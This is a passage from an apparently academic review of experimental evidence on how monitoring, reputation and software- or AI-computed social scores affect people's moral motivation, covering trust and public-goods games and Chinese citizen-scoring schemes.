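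This was a comparison between experiments, and those with observers may have differed in other ways, such as being smaller. In *Image Concerns and the Dynamics of Prosocial Behavior*, Hofmeier and Strang (2023) tested something closer to a score by randomly assigning participants to make a first donation either in view of others or anonymously. Everyone then made a second, anonymous donation. Being seen raised first donations only weakly and had no effect on the second, so it neither licensed people to give less later nor produced a lasting improvement. However, since being seen barely changed the first donation, there was little reason to expect it to change the second.

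These studies support Hong and colleagues' version of licensing over the older one. People seem to relax because others already think well of them, not because they think well of themselves. If so, a high score is most likely to license selfishness towards people who know about it, and there is little reason to expect it to affect what someone does alone. The earlier finding that past volunteers were less likely to volunteer again when their history was public also fits this account. All of this evidence concerns image motivation, and none of these experiments used a score that software had computed from people's past conduct.

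### When monitoring covers only one task

The monitoring a score requires can also change conduct that isn't scored. Belot and Schröder (2013), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, hired 91 students in Germany to take home 780 euro coins, identify where each came from, and bring them back at an agreed time the next day. The job paid €20. The researchers did not check one group's work. They told a second group that they would check one of its four boxes and deduct €1 for more than ten mistakes. For a third group, the limit was two mistakes and the deduction was €15. Nobody was penalised for being late, and the students did not know that the researchers would count the coins for theft.

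Students in both monitored groups were about 35 percentage points more likely to return the coins late. Theft did not change, with three students in each group keeping or swapping coins. Belot and Schröder think the students resented the distrust and took revenge by being late because lateness had no downside for them, while theft would have troubled their consciences. The small fine led to as much lateness as the large one, which suggests that students objected to the checking itself. Extra care with the coins does not seem to explain the delays, because lateness was unrelated to the time students said they spent on the job.

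The benefit of monitoring is less certain than the harm. Belot and Schröder report 40 percent fewer mistakes under the large fine, but the averages were 10.2 without monitoring and 6.9 under the large fine, a drop of a third. Individual results varied so much that chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Without monitoring, 37 percent of students met the third group's standard of no more than two mistakes, compared with 35 percent under the large fine.

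Even if the lateness was revenge, it was aimed only at the people who had done the checking, as was the control aversion in Jena and Trento. Theft, the most morally serious act, stayed the same, though groups of 30 are too small to reveal a moderate change.

Two laboratory studies looked at honesty more directly. In *Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, participants reported their own winnings in two tasks at the same time. When the researchers monitored one task more closely, people lied less in that task and more in the other. *Does Monitoring Reduce the Agent's Preference for Honesty?* first got participants used to working either with or without monitoring. Those used to monitoring tended to cheat when they had the chance, while the others tended to report honestly. Resentment of the monitoring could explain both results, because the same researchers ran the monitored and unmonitored parts.

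Galeotti, Maggian and Villeval (2021), in *Fraud Deterrence Institutions Reduce Intrinsic Honesty*, avoided this problem by testing people away from the inspectors. They observed 708 passengers on buses and trams in Lyon and noted who had validated a ticket. Inspectors from the transport company boarded some vehicles. When a passenger got off, an actor walking behind pretended to find a €5 note on the pavement and asked whether the passenger had dropped it. The passengers did not know they were in a study, and taking the note did not harm the transport company.

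Passengers who had just been inspected were 14 to 19 percent more likely to take the note. The increase was about as large among people who had paid their fare as among those who had not. The paying passengers had no fine to recover, so money cannot explain their behaviour. The effect grew with the number of inspectors, especially among those who had paid. Galeotti and colleagues suggest that a large team makes passengers think cheating is common, and people are less honest when they believe others are dishonest.

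Of this evidence, the Lyon study comes closest to showing that monitoring weakens moral motivation outside the setting being monitored. But it recorded only behaviour, so the motive has to be inferred. The company, not the researchers, decided where inspectors went, so inspected passengers may have differed from the rest. The test also came minutes after the inspection, when some people may still have been upset, and nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day. Software that checks everyone silently might not have this effect, because people would not see a crowd of inspectors and conclude that cheating was common, but a published list of low scorers might have it every day.

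Monitoring can also improve conduct that is not directly rewarded. Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020), in *Conspicuous monitoring and remote work*, ran a field experiment with remote workers in Kenya whose job had several parts. They made the monitors' activity more visible without changing the workers' pay or the monitoring technology, and the workers did better on parts of the job that brought no direct pay. Perhaps the workers were unsure what the monitors were looking at, whereas the nurses in southern Israel probably had a much clearer idea of what was being monitored.

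Whether a score's rules are public may affect how residents behave in matters it does not cover. Rongcheng's rulebook also showed residents which acts did not count. Under Hangzhou's secret model, residents have more reason to behave well everywhere, since any act might be scored. But a resident who behaves well for that reason is still acting for the score, so an operator who saw good conduct spread to unscored matters could not take it as a sign that moral motivation had survived.

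## Whether it matters that the judge is a machine

In nearly all of these experiments the judge was a person, and participants reacted partly to what they thought that person believed about them. For example, agents in Falk and Kosfeld's game objected to a minimum gift only when the principal had chosen it. Software has no opinion of the people it scores, so they may feel less judged and less insulted. But they may also care less about making a good impression, or resent a judge that cannot understand their reasons.

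### Less judged or less understood

Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, argue that people feel freer when only software tracks them, because they worry less about disapproval. They asked 215 MBA students to consider two jobs in which employees wore badges that recorded their social interactions. An algorithm controlled the badge at one company and a human analyst at the other. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated their likelihood of accepting the job at 3.5 with the algorithm and 2.7 with the analyst. They also expected to have more autonomy and worry less about other people's opinions under the algorithm. In two later experiments, people expected more intrinsic motivation under the algorithm as well.

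These results suggest that people find monitoring by software less unpleasant than monitoring by a person. In a follow-up experiment that included a company with no tracking, people preferred that company to both of the companies that tracked employees. Participants were also only predicting how motivated they would feel in an imaginary job.

Feeling less judged can also make people behave worse. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reviews experiments by Alain Cohn and colleagues, who found that people cheated more when they dealt with a machine than with a person, even if the machine had human-like features. People who intended to cheat also tended to choose the machine. The usual explanation is that nobody is there to think badly of them, which would mean they lose image motivation. The effect could reverse when a machine checks people's claims, since they may expect it to catch lies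 better than a human would.

A public moral score differs from these experiments because the judge and the audience are separate. A villager's neighbours still see the stars even if software calculates them. Replacing a human judge with software should therefore weaken image motivation less when the score is public than when only the operator sees it.

Software may also cause less offence than a human judge. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), 382 people did repeated tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or both. The AI gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40 percent, but workers were no less motivated, did not find their treatment less fair, and reacted less emotionally to its evaluations. This suggests that control aversion may be weaker when the controller is a machine. The paper also warns that employers could exploit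 this muted reaction. A low moral score from software might cause less resentment and less shame than one from a person.

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, predict the opposite. They argue that people expect software to ignore context, and so feel they must behave in a narrow way to avoid being misunderstood. One student whose exams were monitored by software said she tried to become "like a mannequin". Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, also argue that the loss of context strongly influences how online workers respond to surveillance. Context matters a great deal in moral judgment. For example, a driver who ran a red light on the way to a hospital might expect a police officer to consider the reason, but would not expect this from a traffic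 camera.

Schlund and Zitek tested their prediction with 157 students on Zoom, who worked in groups to think of themes for an amusement park. After three minutes, either a research assistant or an account called "AI Technology Feed" told them they were not producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone on ideas for attractions. Those monitored by the supposed AI produced an average of 6.1 ideas, compared with 8.4 for those monitored by the assistant. They were also more likely to criticise the monitoring (31 percent compared with 7 percent).

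The assistant had spoken to the students while the AI account had sent text, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 117 people, using written messages in both groups. The gap narrowed, but students under the AI still produced fewer ideas (6.2 against 7.7). They also felt less autonomy, which helped to explain their complaints but not their lower output. Every group received the same criticism however well it had done. The experiments may therefore show how people react to a machine that criticises them without good reason, rather than to machine monitoring in general.

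In another experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. Algorithmic monitoring reduced their sense of autonomy when its purpose was to evaluate them, but not when its purpose was to help them improve. A moral score that brings benefits is an evaluation, so this result supports the pessimistic prediction. However, Raveendhran and Fast also varied the purpose of tracking, and people preferred the algorithm even when the employer would use the data to make decisions. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Many of Raveendhran and Fast's participants were judging a system they had never used, while the Zoom students had just received criticism from one, so people may find software more appealing before they have received negative feedback from it.

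### Volunteers for a food bank

Abel, Dawi and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment on good deeds, reported in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (2026). They recruited 2,280 Americans on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked whether they would spend a few minutes helping a good cause, without naming the cause. The 1,491 who agreed watched a short video about food shortages and wrote a message asking people to donate to a food bank.

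Abel and colleagues told some volunteers that a group of people would rate how effective their message was, and others that an AI would. Some volunteers in both conditions could also earn a cent per point, up to a dollar, and another $10 if their message was among the 20 best. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4, followed the same scoring instructions as the human raters. It rated the quality of charitable work, not moral character, so a low rating meant that someone had written a weak appeal, which is much less personal than a low moral score.

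Without pay, volunteers who expected human raters wrote for 294 seconds on average. Pay added 42 seconds under human evaluation and 26 seconds under AI evaluation. The other measures showed no sign of crowding out. Pay did not reduce the time volunteers spent on the optional task of writing hashtags or the amount they donated to the charity. A week later, the researchers invited everyone to write campaign slogans for no reward. Volunteers who had earlier worked for pay under human evaluation spent about nine seconds longer on the slogans than those who had not, but this could be chance. The estimates are too imprecise to exclude a small loss of motivation.

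Across all volunteers, AI evaluation reduced writing time by about 23 seconds when volunteers were paid, a borderline result (p = 0.07), and by only 7 seconds when they were not. Abel and colleagues then split the volunteers in half by how high a priority each person thought the government should give to food shortages. This is a rough measure of commitment, but the upper half did donate 27 percent more to the food bank. The table shows the change in writing time under AI evaluation compared with human evaluation, adjusted for volunteers' backgrounds.

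| | Less committed volunteers | More committed volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Without pay | −36 seconds | +22 seconds |
| With pay | −40 seconds | −10 seconds |

Less committed volunteers spent 12 to 14 percent less time writing. Neither change among the more committed was distinguishable from zero. Like the reliable blood donors in Zurich, they seem to have lost no motivation, even though in Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's formula the people who care most have the most to lose. Perhaps people who wanted to feed the hungry had reason enough to write well whoever rated the message, while others were motivated more by the thought of a person reading it.

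The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The team's *Pre-analysis Plan* named message quality and donations as the main outcomes and writing time as exploratory. Donations were 4.5 to 6 percent lower under AI evaluation, but chance could explain the drop. Among unpaid volunteers who were less committed, message quality fell by 3.5 points out of 100, but the difference from the more committed group was not statistically significant. Writing time is also a doubtful measure of motivation. Under human evaluation without pay, the more committed volunteers spent no longer writing than the less committed ones, and messages that took longer to write were only slightly better.

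### Why the volunteers did less

Volunteers thought the AI was less fair and less transparent than human raters and, above all, worse at identifying good messages. Without pay, they rated its ability to identify them about 1.1 points lower than the human raters' 7.9 out of 10. Abel and colleagues call this doubt the main explanation for the loss of effort, since there is less point in working hard for an unreliable judge. But when they controlled for this doubt, the loss among less committed volunteers shrank by only about a quarter. An unreliable judge should also matter more when money depends on the rating, yet the loss was about as large without pay.

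The researchers told another group, truthfully, that the AI had instructions to be "human-like" and to consider how sympathetic, moving and relatable a message was. The volunteers believed this and became much more likely to think that emotional language and anecdotes would earn a good rating. But they did not consider the AI any fairer or more effective, and they did not work harder. People who often used AI were more confident in its ratings but did not respond to it any better. The operator of a moral score probably cannot solve the problem just by announcing that its software is designed to take kindness into account.

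One thing missing from a machine's judgment may be recognition from a person. For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 Americans to write captions for 20 photographs and told them that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would grade the results. With either grader, the best 30 percent of captions for each photograph earned a dollar, so workers had no reason to expect more bonuses from one than the other. Workers rated how happy a high score made them, apart from the money, at an average of 4.4 out of 5 with a human grader and 4.1 with ChatGPT.

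Workers with the AI grader wrote longer captions than those with a human grader, averaging 251 characters instead of 229. At any given length, both ChatGPT and human graders rated their captions lower. Adjusting for length is a little awkward because the choice of grader affected it, and without the adjustment human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT. Workers with the AI grader also pasted text into 20 percent of their captions, compared with 10 percent under a human grader, which suggests that they used more outside help, including AI. However, this difference depends heavily on a few workers, since 26 people who pasted text almost every time accounted for at least three quarters of the pasting. The task was ordinary paid work with no moral purpose, but if people responded similarly to a moral score, they would record more good deeds and take less care in doing them.

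### Helping people who are not the judge

Volunteers who do less for an AI may be reacting only to the AI. In five studies with 3,153 participants, Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues (2023) looked for effects on how people treat other people (*Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*). The same team's article for TUM, *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), describes an experiment in which about 1,000 online workers wrote advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. An algorithm guided and evaluated half of them, and a person did the same for the rest. The researchers then invited the workers to give other people advice on writing slogans. Those managed by the algorithm offered about 20 percent less advice, and their advice was worse, although their slogans were about as good as the other group's.

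Crowding out should appear in unscored conduct, and advising other workers is close to that. The people who lost out had not chosen the algorithm, so revenge is a less convincing explanation here than it was for the students who returned the euro coins late. Granulo and colleagues think management by algorithm leads people to see others more as objects. If they are right, the harm would extend to moral motivation. But advice on slogans also helps the company, and workers may have been less willing to do unpaid work for an employer that had put software in charge of them. In Abel's experiment, unpaid volunteers evaluated by AI also spent about 10 percent less time on the optional hashtags, though the result was borderline. Work on the hashtags clearly benefited the organisation that used the AI.

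In a study using written scenarios, people were less willing to help others when an algorithm evaluated their performance, but not when it planned their schedules. The reduction occurred even when a human manager used the algorithm, so putting an official in charge of a moral score may not be enough to prevent it. In a survey of transport and logistics workers, those managed by algorithms were less inclined to help colleagues, but regular contact with colleagues seemed to protect against this. A moral score might therefore discourage helping less in a village where people meet every day than in a large city. However, the surveyed workers were not randomly assigned to their managers, so other differences between them could explain the results.

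### What people choose to show a machine

People also present themselves differently to a machine. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, report 12 studies with 13,342 participants, most of whom took part in real or imaginary applications for jobs, college places or research panels. Participants presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought an AI would assess them. They apparently believed that an AI values analysis more than feeling.

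One of the studies included a group who expected no assessment. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how analytically they approach tasks at 5.4 on average. The average was 5.6 among people who expected a human assessor and 5.9 among those who expected an AI. If the group who expected no assessment answered most honestly, those who expected an AI described themselves least accurately. The differences are small, but they could affect who passes. With a cutoff of 6, 27 percent of participants would have passed under an AI assessor but not under a human one.

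To test the cause, the researchers asked some participants to write down why an algorithm might also focus on emotions and intuition. These participants no longer presented themselves as more analytical than people with a human assessor. When people learned that an AI would make the first selection and a human the final decision, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

In a moral scheme, the same belief might lead residents to favour good deeds that are easy to count. Someone might report three hours of volunteering rather than an evening spent comforting a neighbour, or defend a decision by citing a rule rather than compassion. In one study's exploratory results, people who expected an AI assessor also gave less weight to ethical and social considerations when describing how they approached tasks. But they were applying for a position and may have thought ethics irrelevant to it, whereas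 people who knew that an AI was scoring their morals would have an obvious reason to emphasise ethics.

De Bellis goes further in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, saying that people become "analytical, rule-compliant, predictable" and lose their humanity. Of those three adjectives, the experiments support only "analytical". They measured how people described themselves on one or two occasions, not what they valued. People who spend years describing their good deeds in terms that suit a machine might come to do them for different reasons, but this is speculation.

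### How well language models judge conduct

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether doubts about a machine's moral judgment are justified. It compared language models with people on 500 moral cases, each judged by three people from a pool of five. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict 88 to 89 percent of the time. Two people judging the same case agreed about as often, though matching a majority is somewhat easier than matching one other person. The researchers left out cases that were too simple, so models might do better on everyday conduct. But the five people had similar Central European backgrounds, and the cases were only a sentence or two long, with none of the history that neighbours would know.

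The models often gave different reasons than people did for the same verdict. In one case, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth refuses because the car is stolen. The people and the models all rejected this excuse, but most of the people labeled it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models labeled it morally wrong. In such cases, the models' reasons tended to address the whole situation rather than whether the excuse affected the duty. Their reasons also mentioned promises much less often than people's did. A scoring system that records only verdicts would hide these differences until a case came up where they mattered, such as a broken promise that did no obvious harm.

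Models also seem less likely to recognise informal obligations. The people judged it reasonable for a seller to expect a recommendation from a customer who had bought a good truck from him, but the three leading models did not. Many of villagers' obligations to one another are informal, and a resident might reasonably object to a score that ignored them.

The way someone describes an act can also change the verdict. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models and found that adding emotion to a description could reverse up to 20 percent of their verdicts. Positive emotions made the verdicts more lenient and negative ones harsher. More capable models changed less, and people showed no systematic shift. In a village like Jiakuang Majia, a cheerful report of a deed might therefore earn more points than a flat one.

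*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, adds that models' judgments depend on the language of the question. It also describes a study of dilemmas involving self-driving cars, in which larger models generally favored the same choices as people, but much more rigidly. If 60 percent of residents approve of an act, such a model might side with them almost every time. Its verdicts would be consistent, but residents in the minority would regularly lose points for conduct they considered right.

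People sometimes trust machines on moral questions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people rated models' moral advice as comparable to that of professional ethicists, or better. Abel's volunteers, by contrast, had little trust in an AI to rate a fundraising message. One difference is that people can ignore advice they disagree with, while a score stays on their record. Similarly, people in the call-centre experiment objected to evaluation by software but not to help from it.

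Errors should weaken image motivation, because a score that is often wrong reveals less about a person. Suppose the neighbours in the snow-clearing model cannot see who helped and rely on software that misjudges a share e of villagers, whether they helped or not. Helping then raises the chance of a good verdict from e to 1 − e, and a villager helps if

v − c + μ(1 − 2e)Δₑ ≥ 0,

where Δₑ is the average v of people with good verdicts minus the average v of people with bad ones. With c at 0.7 and μ at 0.4, half the village helps if the software is never wrong. If e is 0.11, roughly the rate at which the leading models disagreed with the majority, Δₑ drops from 0.5 to 0.39 and only 42 percent help. The 30 percent who would help unseen still do.

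Moral motivation could also suffer if people received low scores they did not believe. In terms of cognitive evaluation theory, a low score from a distrusted judge would feel like pressure rather than information. The second part of Abel and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence on this. Volunteers learned whether their message had scored above or below the median, then wrote the slogans. Among unpaid volunteers with below-median messages, those rated by the AI spent 20 percent less time on the slogans than those rated by people, though this result was borderline. Among those with above-median messages, the type of judge made no clear difference.

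## Experiments that gave people social scores

The AI in Abel's experiment rated a single fundraising message. A few researchers have tested something closer to a moral score by grading people and having them play games for money. The two main studies, which both measured behaviour rather than motives, seem to contradict each other. In one, people cooperated less when they could see scores, and in the other they cooperated more.

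### Two games about cooperation

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of their money to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot and divides it equally. With n players and a multiplier of m, someone who starts with e and contributes g ends up with

e − g + mG/n,

where G is the total that everyone contributed. If m is between 1 and n, each contribution makes the group richer and the contributor poorer. Suppose four players have 50 cents each and the organiser triples the pot. If they all contribute everything, each ends up with $1.50. If one of them keeps the 50 cents while the others contribute, that player gets about $1.63 and the others about $1.13.

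In one version of the trust game, two players start with 10 units each. The first can send any amount to the second, who receives double and can return any part of it. If the first player sends all 10, the second has 30 and can leave them both with 15 by returning 15. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the share returned to measure trustworthiness. Returning money is closer to moral conduct than sending it, which is partly a bet on the other player, at least when the players will never meet again and nobody is scoring their behavior.

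### Grades that conduct could not change

For *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust*, Genevsky (2025) recruited 1,116 people on MTurk and asked them about their education, finances, social status and moral behaviour. Participants then played ten rounds of the public goods game, with three new partners each round, and didn't see any results until the end. Some saw a grade of A, B or C for themselves and each partner. They believed the grades were based on the answers to the earlier questions, but Genevsky had assigned the grades at random.

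Visible grades reduced contributions by an average of 1.8, apparently in cents out of a possible 50. Genevsky estimates that people contributed about 17 cents more when all three partners had A's than when all three had C's. The grades therefore affected whom people cooperated with far more than how much they cooperated overall. The average depends on the mix of grades, so the result might differ in a town where nearly everyone had an A.

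Participants who received an A or a B contributed less than people who saw no grades. This looks a little like moral licensing, because a randomly assigned A gave players a good reputation they hadn't earned. But players with an A were also the most sensitive to their partners' grades, so they may simply have felt superior.

In a second study, 773 students played a trust game for credits that would spare them a tedious task. When they could see grades, they sent 0.17 fewer credits out of 10. The evidence for this small drop is weaker than for the drop in the public goods game, because the round without grades always came first and the students may just have become more cautious as they played. Genevsky could rule this out in the public goods game by comparing people who started with grades to people who started without them. Students also returned less to low-graded partners than to high-graded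 partners who had sent the same amount, so C players had less to gain from trusting others.

In a third study, 557 students rated players after seeing each player's grade and contribution in an earlier round, which ranged from nothing to $10. Generosity improved C players' ratings less than A players'. By Genevsky's estimates, a C player who gave the full $10 seemed about as trustworthy as an A player who gave $6. But giving $10 instead of nothing raised a C player's trustworthiness rating by about 2.6 points on a seven-point scale, about twice the largest gap between A and C players, so Genevsky's description of the bias as resistant to contrary evidence is too strong. The students also had some reason to use the grades, since they thought the grades were informative.

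Participants in these studies could not raise or lower their grades through their behaviour. The experiments therefore test the effect of labelling people, which is only part of what a moral score does.

### Grades that people could lose

Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags (2024), in *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, graded people on how they behaved in a trust game. They divided participants at the Technical University of Munich, mostly students, into communities of four who played together for about 20 rounds. The analysis covers 148 people. Everyone started with 1,000 points and an A. Software permanently deducted points from second players who returned less than the fair amount, 75 percent of what they had received. Someone who received 20 units and returned nothing lost 38 points, enough to drop from an A to a C.

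First players could check their partner's grade before deciding how much to send. Participants with the transparent score knew their own grade, their points, and how many points each grade required, while those with the opaque score knew only their grade. A third group had no scores but received reminders to be fair whenever their hidden grade would have dropped. The table shows the averages.

| | Transparent score | Opaque score | Reminders only |
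|---|---|---|---|
| Share returned | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Units sent, out of 10 | 7.92 | 6.41 | 6.41 |

At these rates, someone who sent 10 units would get back about 13.4 with the transparent score but only 10.4 with reminders, so people gained little by trusting others without a score. Most people under the transparent score kept their A to the end. Only 31 percent did so under the opaque score, slightly fewer than the 36 percent who would have kept it with reminders alone.

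Transparency also made people harsher towards low scorers, probably because they felt surer of what a C meant. First players sent partners rated C 6.7 units less than partners rated A under the transparent score, and 3.5 units less under the opaque one, after adjustment for experience and background.

The effect of the opaque score is less certain than the published tests suggest. Loefflad and colleagues report a probability of less than 1 in 1,000 that chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 0.59 and 0.52. With about 50 people in each version and so much variation, they almost certainly reached that figure by counting every decision as separate evidence. But the decisions were not independent, because the same four people in each community kept dealing with one another, and each version had only 12 to 14 communities. The larger gap, between 0.67 and 0.52, is more convincing.

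This experiment is the closest in this section to an AI-run moral score, because software graded people on a record of how fairly they had treated others. But the software followed a simple fixed rule, and the record covered only one kind of conduct for less than an hour.

### Why the results differ

The two studies gave people very different reasons to care about their grades.

| | Genevsky | Loefflad and colleagues |
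|---|---|---|
| Basis of the grade | Chance, presented as questionnaire results | Money returned to partners |
| Effect of good conduct | None | Protected the grade |
| Partners | New ones every round | The same community throughout |
| Comparison group | No grades | Reminders and hidden grades |

People treated low scorers worse in both experiments. In Munich, participants could avoid a low grade by being fair. When most of them did, there were few low scorers to punish, and average trust rose. Genevsky's participants could not change their grades, so their good conduct could not reduce the number of people others distrusted. A real score probably has both effects. It may improve conduct among people who can still protect a good grade and reduce cooperation with those who have already lost one, especially if the rules make recovery impossible.

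A smaller experiment supports this explanation. Ignat, Dang and Shalin (2019), in *The influence of trust score on cooperative behavior*, had 30 people play trust games in groups of six. When players knew nothing about their partners, those who had received money from a partner returned none of it 37 percent of the time. This fell to 8 percent when players saw a score that software had computed from their partner's past conduct. Fixed names such as "Mr. Black" worked just as well, and showing both brought no significant further improvement. Players seem to have cooperated more because partners in later rounds would know their past conduct, whether from memory or from a score.

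Calculated self-interest may not explain all of the improvement in Munich. For every unit a first player sends, a fair second player keeps half a unit and a selfish one keeps two. A selfish player therefore earns more unless selfishness reduces the trust they receive by at least three quarters. Judging by the reported averages, C players under the transparent score still received roughly a quarter as much as A players when partners checked their grades, and partners did not check 40 percent of the time. A selfish player could probably have earned at least as much as a fair one. Participants may not have worked this out, but some may have returned money because they wanted to be fair or because they liked having an A.

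### A low score and low expectations

Scores can also change people's beliefs about what others expect from them. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) studied this with 566 borrowers in a one-round trust game. An investor could keep 10 units or give them all to the borrower, who would receive 30 and could repay any amount. A machine-learning model used borrowers' survey answers to predict whether they would repay more than 10. Borrowers said how much they would repay under each prediction before learning which one applied to them.

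Borrowers repaid an average of 12.15 units when there was no prediction. They repaid 13.45 when the investor knew that the model had predicted a good repayment, and 9.13 when the investor had trusted them despite a bad prediction. The changes occurred mainly among people the model had misjudged. Among those whose other survey answers suggested they were inclined to repay favours, repayments fell from 13.73 to 9.49 after a bad prediction. A wrong score could therefore change people's conduct to match it, and an operator who checked the score against that conduct would overestimate its accuracy.

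When the investor knew about a bad prediction from human experts, it had almost no effect on repayment, which averaged 12.03. Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers thought investors had more faith in experts than in algorithms. Ignoring an expert's warning would then have seemed kinder and more deserving of repayment.

Borrowers believed that investors who had ignored the algorithm's bad prediction expected only 5.79 units back, compared with 12.56 when there was no prediction. When the researchers controlled for these beliefs, the effect of the predictions on repayment largely disappeared. This suggests that a low score could make people behave worse by convincing them that nobody expects much of them, without making them care less about others. However, borrowers stated these beliefs after choosing their repayments, so some may have reported low expectations to excuse repaying little. Answering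 for both predictions may also have encouraged them to give different amounts. The predictions came from a survey rather than a record of conduct, so they were not moral scores in the full sense.

### Conduct once the score is gone

Suppose the Munich participants would have returned 52 percent without any score. The rise to 67 percent could mean that their moral motivation stayed the same and the score added another reason worth 15 points. The result would also be 67 percent if their moral motivation had shrunk to 40 points while the score added 27, or grown to 60 while the score added seven. We therefore cannot infer from better conduct under a score whether moral motivation grew, shrank or stayed the same. The 52 percent is also an imperfect baseline, because people who received only reminders still knew that an institution was monitoring them.

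None of the main studies observed what people did after losing their scores. Genevsky's unscored rounds came before the scored ones, and Bauer and Gill's borrowers made decisions for only one round. *Factors Influencing Perceived Legitimacy of Social Scoring Systems* (Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags, 2023), a second paper about the Munich participants, reports what people said they would return if they played again "under the same conditions", which for the scored groups meant with the score still running. Under the transparent score, people who felt more controlled intended to return less. This may be a sign of control aversion, but it is a correlation among about 50 people answering a hypothetical question.

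*How the Types of Consequences in Social Scoring Systems Shape People's Perceptions* (Loefflad and Grossklags, 2024) reports an experiment with 375 people that used the same kind of question. Each participant's score was private during the game, but participants knew it would matter in an imaginary scenario afterwards, where a good score brought either cultural benefits or a better chance of university admission.

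Three quarters finished with a good score, meaning more than 985 points. In the earlier experiment, only 36 percent of people who received reminders alone stayed above roughly the same threshold. A private score may therefore have much of the effect of a public one. But the two groups were in different experiments, and the later one had no unscored group.

The participants then said how much they would return if they played again and received 20 units. Good scorers said 14.5 on average and bad scorers 12.7, close to the fair amount of 15. For bad scorers, this was a large improvement on how they had first played. Good scorers who thought the system was legitimate intended to return more, but there was no such link among bad scorers. Loefflad and Grossklags suggest that bad scorers may have felt coerced, which would be an extrinsic reason to behave well. The evidence for this is weak, because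 there were only 92 bad scorers and promising to be fair cost them no money. They were also in the bad group because they had played selfishly, so some improvement was likely anyway.

Ignat and colleagues mention earlier experiments, by Huck and colleagues and by Semmann and colleagues, in which cooperation declined once players could no longer recognise one another. As with the hospital badges, this decline would suggest crowding out only if the players became less cooperative than people who had never had a reputation to protect.

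### An experiment that would measure the motive

To find out, researchers would need to measure people's conduct before, during and after the time they have a score, and compare it with the conduct of people who never had one. The table shows imagined results for the share of money that people return in a trust game.

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never scored | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
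| Scored, moral motivation unchanged | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Scored, moral motivation crowded out | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Scored, moral motivation crowded in | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Without the unscored group, a researcher might read the fall from 0.52 to 0.45 as crowding out, even though boredom alone could cause it. All three scored groups look the same while the score is running.

Experiments have addressed parts of this question. One in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials, compares 20 rounds of a public goods game with and without an AI score. One registered hypothesis is that AI scores weaken a community's own enforcement, but such an effect would not show whether people's motives had changed. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) had 120 people play a game called Clean Up in groups of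 five, both identifiably and anonymously. Half the groups started with the identifiable version and half with the anonymous one. Adding groups that stayed anonymous throughout would show whether having been identifiable changed how people later behaved when anonymous.

The final test should ask participants to divide money with a stranger who has no decision to make and cannot find out who they are. In another trust game or public goods game with the same partners, people may contribute less after a score ends because they expect others to do so, even if their own motives have not changed. Loefflad and colleagues asked a hypothetical question about dividing money in this way before their experiment. Asking it again afterwards, with real money, would have been an inexpensive first step. A different research team should run the test, so that participants who resented the scoring cannot use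 it to punish the team that scored them.

It would also be worth offering the same decision while the score is running, with a guarantee that it will not count. This could reveal crowding out that disappears once the score is removed. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), a study of people playing alongside human or AI teammates, offers a useful model. Its 236 participants played ten rounds of a public goods game and a separate, single game in which they could cooperate or defect. They also rated how socially appropriate different contributions were. Such ratings, together with questions about what others expect, would help to separate a change in motives from the change in beliefs that Bauer and Gill found.

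Because people influence their neighbours, researchers should randomly assign whole communities to private scores, public scores, or public scores with rewards, each of which could affect motives differently. Another group should receive fixed random grades like Genevsky's, to separate the effect of being labelled from the effect of trying to earn a grade. Researchers should follow the same individuals throughout so that changes in membership do not affect the result.

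The experiment would need nearly 500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, if the shares people return vary as much as they did in the Munich group that received reminders. Allowing for people influencing one another would raise that number, though measuring everyone beforehand would lower it. The scores should also run for months, with another test some weeks after they end, because a laboratory session is probably too short to change why people behave well.

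## Government and community schemes that score citizens

Some Chinese local governments have scored whole communities for years, far longer than any laboratory experiment. But officials did not choose these communities at random, and hardly anyone measured residents' motives before the scoring began. The schemes therefore tell us more about how governments design moral scores than about how scores change people.

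Many foreign accounts describe a different system. In *Китай, де за вами стежать навіть сміттєві баки*, an article on a Ukrainian television channel's website, Nesterenko (2026) claims that one giant database uses AI cameras, bank transactions and online activity to rate every Chinese citizen around the clock. People supposedly lose points for crossing on a red light or playing video games for too long, and a low rating supposedly keeps them off fast trains.

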